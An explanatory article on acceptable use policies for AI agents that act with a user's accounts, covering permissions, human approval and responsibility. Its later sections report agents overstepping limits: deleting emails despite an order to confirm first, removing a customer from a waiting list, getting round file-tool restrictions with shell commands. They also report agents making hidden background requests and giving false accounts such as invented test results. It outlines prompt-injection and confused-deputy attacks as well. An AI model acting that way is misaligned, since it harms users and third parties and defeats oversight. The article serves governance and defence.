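# Acceptable use policies for AI agents: permissions, human approval and responsibility

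## What is an AI agent that acts for a user?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little prompting. The language model takes in text and produces text, like the one behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The tools are other programs, such as a mail service, a calendar or a web browser, which carry out the instructions in some of that text.

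If a user asks a chatbot for help postponing a delivery, it drafts a message to the supplier, which the user reads, edits if necessary and sends. An agent can find the supplier's address in the user's mailbox, write the message and send it from the user's account, possibly before anyone has read it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from five countries similarly distinguish generative AI, which makes content for a human to use or act on, from agentic AI, which plans and acts without needing a human to step in. The agencies also point out that agents work on "underspecified objectives". For example, a user who asks only for a delivery to be postponed leaves the agent to decide whom to write to, what to propose and what to concede.

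An acceptable use policy sets out what an organisation or provider allows people to do with a system, and now what it allows the system's agents to do. An employer writes one for its staff, and a company such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes one for its customers. When a person had to send whatever the system drafted, rules about people covered most of what could happen. An agent can act without that step, so its actions need their own rules.

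In an invented but ordinary case, an office administrator at a firm of forty people has an agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar, the shared files and a purchasing account. The mailbox receives suppliers' invoices and colleagues' notes about sick leave, and the calendar includes the two directors' appointments. Everyone in the firm works from the shared files, and the firm pays for whatever the agent orders through the purchasing account. The administrator wants help with reordering supplies and arranging meetings, and wants the agent to take over answering suppliers' routine questions. Though routine, each of these tasks affects someone other than the administrator.

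### From a request to a sent email

The agent reaches the mailbox through a connector, which lets an agent read from or act in another service. Connectors can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call other services' tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the standard and released it in November 2024, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The current version dates from 28 July 2026.

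Suppose that the administrator's mail service offers its tools through MCP, and that the administrator wants Thursday's delivery of chairs moved to Friday. Under the rules for access in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the work runs roughly like this:

1. The administrator picks the mailbox in the agent's settings. The agent's software sends a first request with no credentials, and the mail service answers with an error that names the scope required. A scope is the part of an account that a grant of access covers, for example reading mail but not sending it.
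2. A browser window opens on a sign-in page that belongs to the mail service's side of the exchange. The administrator signs in, sees a request to read and send mail, and consents. The agent never holds the password, a point that the software company WorkOS makes at the start of its guide, WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?*.
3. The agent's software receives an access token, a long string of characters that it presents in place of a password. The token works for this one service, and the software must attach it to every request. A refresh token may come with it, which the software can later exchange for a new access token without troubling the administrator again.
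4. The software requests the list of available tools. The list might include one tool for searching mail, one for reading a message, one for saving a draft and one for sending. The model receives this list along with the administrator's request.
5. The model produces a tool call, which is a single request to an outside program, such as "send this email" or "delete this file". Here the first call is a search for the supplier's latest message. The mail service checks the token, runs the search and returns the messages as text, which the model then reads.
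6. The model produces a second call, this time to the sending tool, with the supplier's address and a few lines proposing Friday. The mail service sends the message. To the supplier it looks like any other email from the administrator.

A person or a rule could have stopped this email at several points. The administrator could have refused consent in the second step, or agreed to reading alone. The last call would then have failed, whatever the model wrote. The mail service would have returned an error naming the missing scope, and the software could have requested wider access from the administrator. The firm could also have blocked the connector before any of this. In ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent for office tasks, a customer's IT managers control which tools the agent can connect to and what actions it can take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built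 to finish the job*. The agent's software can also hold the message back after the model makes the call, though little can be stopped once the mail service has sent it. The software can show the administrator an approval prompt, which is a request to the user, during a task, to allow or refuse one action. Or it can submit the call to an automated review, in which a second model or a fixed rule lets the action run, blocks it or refers it to a person.

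In the second step, the administrator consented to the agent sending mail, before this email existed. The token shows only that general permission, not that anyone approved sending this message to this supplier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the email either. Support for the whole authorization procedure is optional, and human oversight of tool calls is only recommended, as IntuitionLabs notes. Whether a person must approve the email before it is sent depends on the product and on settings that the user or the employer has chosen.

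An agent can also get access without a connector. Since 2 December 2026, OpenAI's consumer agents, which the company calls dots, can sign in to websites with the user's saved logins once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the agent has its own browser on OpenAI's computers and that, according to OpenAI, the model does not see the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password. Hiding the password protects it but does less to limit what the agent can do. A signed-in browser session usually has no setting that lets the agent read but not send. Unless the agent's own controls prevent it, the agent can press most of the buttons that the user could.

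### What persistence adds

So far, the agent has acted on the administrator's requests. A persistent agent keeps its access and memory between tasks and can also start work on a schedule or in response to an event. OpenAI uses the term "persistent agent" for agents that it runs inside the company.

The administrator's agent might run on a schedule, going through the mailbox at seven every morning. It could also act on a trigger, which is a set condition such as the arrival of an invoice. OpenAI already sells agents that work in both ways. Its workspace agents, which teams build and share within an organisation, keep running in the cloud while the user is away. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reports that they can start at set times or respond to requests in the messaging app Slack.

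An approval prompt may then go unanswered, because the administrator may be on a train at seven in the morning, or on leave for a fortnight. Either the work waits, which defeats much of the purpose, or the agent goes ahead under a standing permission, a rule set in advance that allows a whole kind of action, forbids it or refers it back to a person. Triggers also let outsiders help start the agent's work. Anyone who knows the firm's address can send an email, and an email can contain text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

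Memory lets an agent use information from one task in later ones. A dot starts with what ChatGPT has already stored about the user and learns how that person likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Workspace agents also "remember what they've learned", according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*. This usually saves trouble, because an administrator doesn't have to explain twice which supplier sells the right paper. But a remark such as "the usual supplier is fine", made about a box of envelopes in March, could influence an order for forty desks in November.

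An agent also tends to keep its access by default after the task ends. Xcelcor explains that after a user approves a dot's sign-in to a website once, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Refresh tokens can have a similar effect on connectors. The six cyber security agencies illustrate the problem with a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks those permissions only on the day it deploys the agent. The administrator's agent, with its mailbox and purchasing account, is a smaller example of the same problem.

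Some organisations have begun to write rules for agents that run unattended. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights* (2026) covers agents that staff set up for themselves in ordinary office software to run on a schedule or in response to an event. Before anyone switches one on, the department wants a manager or responsible officer to approve it in writing. It also wants an entry in an internal inventory describing what the agent does, so that IT staff know how many agents there are. In one of its examples, an organisation may reasonably forbid agents to send automatic reports to a group address, because the person who set up the agent cannot always know who is in the group.

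### Agents on the market in late 2026

Two large companies released persistent agents to the general public in September 2026. Meta released the first, Muse, on 8 September in the United States for people aged 18 and over, and made most uses free. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

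Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it every day, as reported by Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. If 10 million people have created one, that would be about 2.5 million daily users. The percentage comes from Meta, which sells the product, but daily use is probably a better guide than the number of accounts to how many people rely on an agent. Zuckerberg said that popular uses included connecting the agent to email and calendars. People also use it to shop. Muse pays through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts, and Plaid told Meta that it had not seen such activity with its connector on any other service.

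OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026), each dot works from its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can work directly on the user's laptop. The user chooses the apps and sets what the dot may do without asking, as OpenAI explains in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, but its connections to the user's apps are then read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass an automated review. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for the tester's approval before sending it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives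 an example from private life, in which a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have a dot. On 2 December OpenAI extended the service to its $20-a-month plan, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. That covers much of what the office administrator wants.

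Workplace agents differ more in who controls them than in what they can do. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, carries out multi-step tasks on a schedule, using the user's files and apps. It can also use the user's computer in the background, which MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) compares to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent. OpenAI tells users that they decide what ChatGPT Work can access and when it needs their approval, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. The employer's IT managers also have their own controls.

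OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents, which an employer sets up for one defined job, such as procurement or processing invoices. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that customers can manage these agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's set of governance and security controls. A specialist agent has its own identity and credentials, whereas the administrator's agent works through the administrator's accounts, so its emails and orders appear to outsiders to come from the administrator.

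The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The administrator's arrangement conflicts with that advice because it gives the agent access to a purchasing account and to a mailbox containing notes about sick leave. The market, however, is moving towards wider use of agents. Since 18 November 2026, organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan have had dots by default unless they opt out, and each member can create one. A firm on that plan may well have agents at work before it has written any rules for them.

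## What did the policies of 2024 cover, and what did they miss?

Organisations that wrote rules for AI in 2023 and 2024 were mostly thinking of chatbots. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and staff were soon using it for work. The rules that governments, universities and professional bodies wrote in response are similar. They generally tell people not to paste in confidential data, to use approved tools, to check output before using it, to disclose their use of AI and to remember that they are responsible for the result.

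### Four sets of rules and what became of them

Australia's rules came from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology. Its first interim guidance, issued in July 2023, let staff use chatbots largely as a search engine or a source of generic templates, according to iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*. The second version, *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023), had two "golden rules". Staff should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and they should assume anything they typed into a public tool could become public.

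The agency illustrated the rules with invented employees. Nick may get a template for a project plan from ChatGPT if he leaves out the names of the project, his agency and the staff. Roque, who is writing requirements for a tender, may look up monitor resolutions but should not use the word "tender". In these examples, a person decides what to type, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) replaced the interim guidance in October 2025.

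The UK Government began in June 2023 with its short *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*. It barred civil servants from entering sensitive information or personal data into chatbots, and listed "authoring messages" as an inappropriate use because the prompt could reveal a policy not yet public. In January 2024 the government replaced it with the much longer *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, which was mainly for people planning or building systems. The government has since withdrawn the framework in favour of an AI Playbook. According to the Playbook's preface, the government had itself called the framework "incomplete" and "dynamic".

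Lawyers had their own rules. In November 2023 the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, published its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which covers what lawyers put into a system and what they do with the results. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national association for US lawyers, followed in 2024 with Formal Opinion 512, which the D.C. Bar says covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and fees.

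California replaced its guidance in May 2026 with a version that covers agents. Opinion 512 remains in use, and the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* cites it as authority in 2026. Some states have added their own opinions on agents. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon's opinion, from February 2026, allows law firms to use agents to collect details from prospective clients, subject to conditions.

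### The usual clauses, applied to the administrator's agent

The rule against pasting in confidential data works when a person chooses what to type. The State Bar of California relied on this when it told lawyers to anonymise client information before entering it. The office administrator doesn't choose which messages the agent can read. Once the administrator consents, the connector gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, including new messages such as a note about sick leave that a colleague writes six months later. The administrator could honestly claim to have kept the rule, having pasted nothing.

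The Digital Transformation Agency recognised part of this problem in 2023, when it warned staff that a tool might infer sensitive information from everything they had entered over time. An agent with access to a mailbox has years of accumulated material from the start.

The clause also addresses only the risk to data that reaches the company behind the chatbot. An agent can also disclose information to other people. It might, for example, tell a supplier that the chairs must come on Friday because the colleague who signs for deliveries is in hospital.

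The clause on approved tools treats approval as a decision about a product, made before staff start using it. Australian public servants had to check whether they needed to get approval or register. If a tool required a login, they were to create a unique password rather than reuse the one for their work account. That advice kept the tool and the work account separate, but a connector links them without anyone revealing a password.

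The product can also change after it is approved. Suppose the administrator's firm approved ChatGPT for drafting in 2024. The name on the firm's list is still correct, but ChatGPT now includes agents that can read mail and place orders. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* of the Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's benefits ministry, partly addresses this by requiring staff to get fresh approval for any significant change in how they use an approved tool, such as using personal data with it for the first time. An administrator who remembered the sick-leave notes would see that connecting the mailbox counts as such a change, but someone who saw the connector as just another button in a familiar program might miss this.

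The requirement to check output before use is the clause that fits agents worst. Under the Australian guidance, someone with the appropriate skills was to review output "before using it", and California's lawyers had to review everything before submitting it to a court. Both rules depend on having time to review the text before it is used. A chatbot's user can take as long as they like. But when the administrator's agent writes to the supplier, the model's output is the tool call that sends the email, so the supplier can read the message as soon as the administrator can. Other outputs, such as cancelling a meeting or ordering paper, contain little to proofread.

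A strict reader could say the clause forbids the agent from sending anything the administrator has not read. Some organisations may want that rule, but the firm would have adopted it by accident, and the agent could no longer answer suppliers at seven in the morning while the administrator is on a train.

The UK Government's framework accepted that a chatbot on a public website has to answer too quickly for human review. Departments therefore had to test such a chatbot fully before launch, check it regularly afterwards and give users a way to report bad answers. Similar precautions would suit an agent, but they would be harder for the administrator, who has a page of settings and other work to do, than for a department with a project team.

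Disclosure is easier to fix. The British guidance of June 2023 told civil servants to cite the tool in a footnote, with its web address and any sources they had used as inputs. That works for a briefing paper, because the person who finishes it can add the note. The agent's email goes out in the administrator's name without a person finishing it. A fixed line at the foot of every message would solve most of this problem, and the 2024 framework already called for a label on any automated response visible to the public, including emails. The line would not disclose the agent's role when it moves a meeting or places an order.

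A disclosure rule from 2026 works for agents, although its examples concern documents. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that Australia's Department of Finance does not require staff to disclose AI use in routine drafting that they have reviewed and approved. They must disclose it if readers could mistake the content for human work, or if no subject-matter expert has checked it. The agent's unreviewed email to the supplier would probably need disclosure on both grounds.

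The clause on responsibility holds up best as a principle. Columbia University's *Best Practices for Responsible AI Use* states that "Responsibility does not transfer to the tool." This still applies to agents, but some of the older wording does not fit them well. The British guidance of 2023 made users responsible for "their own actions" when using AI tools. If an administrator's agent orders forty desks in November because of a remark about envelopes in March, the administrator took no action in November and may not know about the order until the desks arrive. The Australian rule that staff must be able to explain and justify their decisions is also hard to apply. To explain the order, the administrator would need a record of what the agent read and did, and the interim guidance did not require one.

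### What had no clause at all

The Australian guidance of November 2023, the British guidance of June 2023 and the Californian guidance of November 2023 have no clause on any of these matters:

- Granting access. The firm would need to settle who may connect an agent to an account and with what scope, and whether to tell the colleagues whose messages the agent will read.
- Actions that the agent starts itself. Someone has to decide whether it may run on a schedule or a trigger, and who looks at the results while the administrator is on leave.
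- Standing permissions. These would cover which messages and purchases can go ahead without an approval prompt, up to what sum, and who may change the limit.
- Connectors. The firm would need a list of services that staff may link, and a procedure for when one of them offers the agent a new tool.
- Stopping an agent. Somebody must be able to switch it off quickly, and to withdraw its access if the administrator leaves the firm.

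The UK's 2024 framework came closer. It said organisations should be confident that a tool could reach only the parts of their data it needed for its task. This is a version of least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The framework also advised "extreme caution" about installing unverified extensions.

One of its security scenarios closely resembles the administrator's situation. A department's internal chatbot scans the attachments that staff post and suggests links to relevant files. Someone unknowingly posts an attachment containing a prompt injection, and the chatbot's links then lead to an outside website. The authors rated the impact as medium because the chatbot only produced links. They said it would be much greater if the chatbot's responses sent emails or modified records, and recommended that a human review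 any such action first.

At least one government had foreseen the danger by January 2024, but its warning appeared in security advice for people deploying AI systems. At that time, an office worker would normally have needed developers to build a system that let a language model act on a mailbox. The administrator can now set one up by signing in and consenting, and makes decisions that a project team was expected to make under the framework.

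### Did older rules already cover this?

Few large organisations relied on an AI policy alone. The Department for Work and Pensions publishes its AI policy as part of a cross-referenced suite of security policies, so a rule missing from one may appear in another. Australian public servants had to follow their own agency's technology policies first. The Alabama State Bar holds that AI creates no new ethical duties for lawyers, but that existing ones, such as confidentiality and supervision, apply when they use it. Its opinion applies those duties to agents too, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

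Suppose, then, that the administrator's firm had good rules on access control, delegated mailboxes and third-party apps before anyone there had heard of ChatGPT.

Access control rules usually specify which employees may open which systems. If an administrator may open a mailbox and a purchasing account, an agent working with the administrator's permissions passes the same checks. The agent also does not break a ban on sharing passwords, because the administrator has not shared any.

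Rules on delegated mailboxes fit agents much better. When a firm lets a human assistant send mail for a director, it can name the assistant, limit what the assistant may do and end the arrangement when the assistant changes jobs. The same steps would give an agent a definite permission, a scope and an end date, but they would not cover what it should write. A firm rarely writes down that an assistant must not accept a price rise or mention a colleague's illness, because it expects the assistant to know. With an agent, somebody has to state those limits in advance or read the messages.

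If a policy requires the IT department to approve any outside app before staff link it to a company account, it would catch a mailbox connector from an unfamiliar supplier. It could easily miss an agent that arrives as a new feature of an approved product. The rule also covers only whether the connection is allowed, so it doesn't distinguish a request to move a delivery from an order for forty desks, though both may be legitimate uses of an approved connection.

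The objection therefore holds for granting and withdrawing access, if the firm has rules on this and someone realises that they apply to agents. A firm of forty people may have few such rules in writing. The objection is weaker on what the agent does once it has access. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* describes established governance frameworks as a strong foundation for adopting AI, but also warns that "traditional technical controls may not address risks related to AI capabilities".

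California's lawyers already had strict duties of confidentiality and competence, which still apply, but the state's Supreme Court also asked for guidance on agents. In response, the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires lawyers to limit any "persistent or automated access" that agents have to email and client files. It also prohibits lawyers from letting an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

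A careful lawyer might have worked all this out from the old duty of confidentiality, but the State Bar of California evidently did not want to depend on every lawyer doing so. It has also drafted changes to the professional rules themselves, in *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*.

### How far have organisations caught up?

Many organisations had no AI policy to update. Paine's *A CISO's Guide to Generative AI Policy* cites a 2024 survey by Splunk, a security software company, in which 34% of respondents said their organisation had no acceptable use policy for generative AI and 91% said their security teams were using public generative AI tools. Together, these figures imply that at least a quarter of respondents worked in organisations whose security teams used these tools without a policy.

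The respondents were all security and IT leaders, who should know whether a policy exists, but Splunk has a stake in the subject. The survey also does not show how many organisations have rules for agents. Of the leaders surveyed, 92% said they would need to keep revisiting their policies.

Documents from 2025 and 2026 give a more direct but patchy picture. Australia has updated its rules for the agencies that build and run agents more than its rules for individual staff. The Digital Transformation Agency's October 2025 staff guidance, *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, explains AI tools in terms of a prompt and an output. Its three principles are much the same as in 2023: safeguard information, assess outputs critically and take ownership of decisions. But staff may now enter ordinary official information, subject to their agency's policies.

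In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agents to its technical standard. Its requirements, set out in *Whole of AI lifecycle*, include that a human be accountable for what each agent does. But they apply to agencies exploring or using agents, and a public servant who wanted to connect a personal agent to a work calendar would learn little from the three staff principles about whether to do it.

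Some rules issued in 2026 still cover only drafting and similar help. North Central University's *Acceptable Use of AI* (2026), an appendix to the university's AI policy dated 12 January, lists first drafts of emails, summaries of articles and project timelines among the good uses of AI. Staff must check the facts and "customize and edit content substantially" before using any output. The appendix recommends Microsoft Copilot, which it describes as integrated with the email program Outlook, but gives no advice on what an assistant may do inside a mailbox.

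The guidance from Australia's Department of Finance, issued in March and April, is stricter about data. According to IDM, it bases the choice of tools staff may use on the data's classification, not on the task. That makes sense for a chatbot, where the main worry is who sees the text. For an agent, the task matters at least as much, because a mailbox has the same classification whether the agent searches it or sends email from it.

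The Department for Work and Pensions updated its policy on 9 April 2026. The policy covers all AI tools and defines AI output as any content a tool generates. Its fourteen main statements deal with approval, data, accuracy and disclosure. None mentions agents, connectors or standing access, though other policies in the suite may partly cover them.

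## What goes wrong when an agent acts with a user's authority?

The incidents reported so far have five main causes: an agent does more than the user asked, sends something to the wrong place, misreads or loses an instruction, follows text that an outsider planted, or uses its access on behalf of someone with less access. Some incidents have more than one cause, so any grouping is rough.

### Overreach

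An agent overreaches when it acts on its own in ways that go beyond what the user asked for. In a case that ABC News reported on 10 August 2026, a user in Australia had an AI assistant book gym classes. The agent made changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which issued a notice about the case the next day, calls such behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. The user may have noticed nothing wrong at first, since the booking went through, and the harm fell on a customer who had not been consulted.

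OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which AI models behaved in unintended ways, which *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) treats as a new problem for finance chiefs. But some unrequested activity comes from the product's design. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which NewCore, a company that sells controls for agents, gave its staff xAI's assistant, Grok Bot. Over five days, two of the bots made 31 requests to services such as email, calendars and Slack while nobody was talking to them. One owner's bot made requests even though the owner had refused its offer of a morning check-in four times. None of the 31 requests appeared in the bot's chat history. xAI replied that background check-ins were a built-in feature, and it has since added a setting that lets an organisation's administrators turn them off. It is hard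 to maintain that the owner who refused four times asked for this activity by switching the product on, even if other users could be said to have asked for whatever it does by default.

### The wrong recipient

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, used Grok Bot to set up a personal "CFO" agent to report on his bank accounts once a month. Business Insider published his story in October 2026, and Heaton retells it. Mac gave the agent read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent instead posted the report to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. The report showed Mac's personal balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. His head of product wrote to say that Mac had presumably meant to post the company's balance.

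Mac had given the agent read-only access to his bank. No money moved, but the limit did not restrict where the agent could send what it had read. The agent could reach his work Slack because he had connected it to another of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, traces the leak to the agents' sharing one cloud computer. Afterwards Mac disconnected everything, including Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services.

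The office administrator's agent can similarly both read a colleague's note about sick leave and write to suppliers. Each permission looks reasonable when the administrator grants it, but the risk comes from the agent having both.

### Misread and lost instructions

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, posted on X about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had been managing her email. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her messages without confirming. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Pring (2026), in *Meta exec goes viral after AI email assistant deletes her entire inbox*, writes that it deleted the whole inbox.

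Yue works on making AI systems do what people intend, so inexperience is unlikely to explain what happened. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the lesson that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Yue's instruction to "confirm before acting" was only part of the text the model had to process, and evidently nothing outside the model enforced it. With an approval prompt, the agent's software holds the tool call until the user answers.

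*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work on a user's own computer, describes two ways instructions can fail. The model may not follow an instruction it has been given, or the instruction may have disappeared. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long session the software condenses what came earlier, and a rule the user gave at the start may be lost. A better model would not solve this second problem, because the rule is no longer in the text it receives.

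Agents also misread requests that are clear to a person. Zhong and colleagues found agents that deleted files users had asked them to archive or rename. In another report, an agent understood a request to delete a file named "~" but got the command wrong. On many computers that character is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and the agent deleted that folder.

### Prompt injection

Unlike the accidents above, prompt injection requires someone who intends harm and can get text in front of the agent. It works because a model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

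Email is the easiest way for an attacker to reach an agent. Heaton describes phishing emails, documented by the security companies Barracuda and Malwarebytes, that contain instructions for AI assistants in text that software can read but people can't see. In one example, the attacker instructed an assistant that summarised the mailbox to add a fake priority task, which was to change a supplier's bank details.

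Suppose the administrator's agent received that email at seven in the morning. It would read the whole message, including the hidden part, and produce its usual to-do list. The administrator would arrive at nine and find "update bank details for the chair supplier" between two real tasks. If the administrator made the change, the next payment would go to the attacker, even if the agent had no access to the bank.

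Planted text can also make an agent leak information. Willison describes an earlier demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Slack AI, the assistant built into the messaging app. An attacker placed text in Slack that affected how the assistant answered other users. When a user asked for a stored access key, the assistant replied with an error message and a link to "reauthenticate". The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker's server.

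Attempts are probably becoming more common. Stojan's *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026) cites a July report from Check Point Research, part of a security company, in which detections of longer malicious texts of this kind rose roughly fivefold. The increase may reflect better detection, and the detected attempts did not necessarily cause losses. Ordinary mistakes also do a lot of damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells data security and could benefit from a high count.

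### The confused deputy

An agent may also carry out one person's request with another person's permissions. Security specialists call this the confused deputy: someone with little access gets a trusted program with more access to act for them. In the guidance of the six cyber security agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners work through the pattern with the procurement agent whose broad permissions the organisation checks only once. The scenario continues roughly as follows:

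1. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust what it does.
2. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses. It might be a program that looks up delivery dates, which nobody had thought worth protecting.
3. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent carries them out with its own permissions, changing contracts and approving payments that the attacker could not have touched directly.
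4. No alert goes off. The logs record a trusted agent doing the sort of thing it normally does, which delays detection.

The attacker in this scenario may well use prompt injection in the third step. The attack is so damaging because, in the second half of that step, the financial system checks the agent's permissions without identifying who made the request.

An insider can also exploit a confused deputy, using an open request rather than hidden text. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have recorded what the employee had been doing.

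A milder version could happen at the firm of forty people. A colleague who has no right to buy anything emails the administrator to ask for a new monitor. The agent, which has a purchasing account and instructions to handle routine requests, orders one. The colleague meant no harm and hid nothing, but the firm's rule about who may spend money has stopped working.

A case from June 2026 may be a real example of a compromised tool. Jason Weitzman, a Californian entrepreneur and former information security director, found hundreds of euros in fraudulent gift card purchases. He attributed them to a third-party add-on for Claude, which he believes had reached payment information stored on his computer. *East Bay Man Says His Bank Account Was Hacked Via Claude Add-On* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied responsibility but agreed to reimburse him after journalists made inquiries. The refund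 doesn't confirm his explanation.

### 290 reports of mishandled files

Single cases cannot show which causes are common. The study by Zhong and colleagues gives better evidence, at least for agents that write software and work directly on a user's files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

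The 290 reports do not all carry the same weight. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a flaw without a demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290, reviewed its output and refined their definitions.

They looked for causes in the model, the software that runs its tool calls, and the user's review. A report could count under more than one of these.

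| Where a cause lay | Reports | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instruction not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| The agent's software | 218 | Safeguard failed (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80), prompt too uninformative to judge (31) |

The software's share is large partly because it was supposed to stop the model's bad commands, so one event can easily count against both. A rule that blocks one way of doing something may also leave other ways open. In 77 reports, the agent got around a restriction on its file tools by issuing a command instead. For example, the software might stop the agent from opening a file with the reading tool, and the agent would then print the file's contents with a standard command.

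In 80 of the 105 reports that involve user review, the user had let actions run without being asked, so nobody reviewed them. Users often did this because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts are closer to a failure of review, because the prompts gave the user little information about the action. For example, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

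Of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports gave enough detail to tell, 40% of the losses could not be fully recovered. In 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. An agent's own report that the job went well is therefore weak evidence, which matters to an administrator who reads only the morning summary.

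These percentages cover only complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions went smoothly. People who post on GitHub are mostly programmers, and they are more likely to report a wiped drive than a misplaced file. Prompt injection may also be undercounted, since the affected user never noticed the problem in 8% of the cases where user awareness was known. An office agent that sends email would have a different mix of failures, probably with fewer malformed commands and more messages to the wrong people.

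### How common are unauthorised actions?

Salt Security, which sells security for the interfaces programs use to call one another, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. Of these, 49.8% had confirmed or suspected that, in the past 12 months, an agent took an action their organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". The headline of Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), published on 18 November, presented this as half of companies having confirmed unauthorised actions by AI agents, but the figure includes suspected actions.

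The headline overstates this. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) points out that suspected cases count alongside confirmed ones. The respondents are not a representative sample of organisations that use agents, and the definition is very wide. An agent with broad standing permission does many things that nobody explicitly authorised individually, and an unexpected action may be harmless or even welcome.

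Still, some of what respondents described was serious. Of those who reported such an action, 41.9% said an agent had changed or deleted data, and 32.5% (about 16% of everyone surveyed) said one had reached information it should not have been able to reach. Other cases may have gone unnoticed, since only 12.5% of respondents said they could consistently trace everything their agents did, from the first instruction to the outcome.

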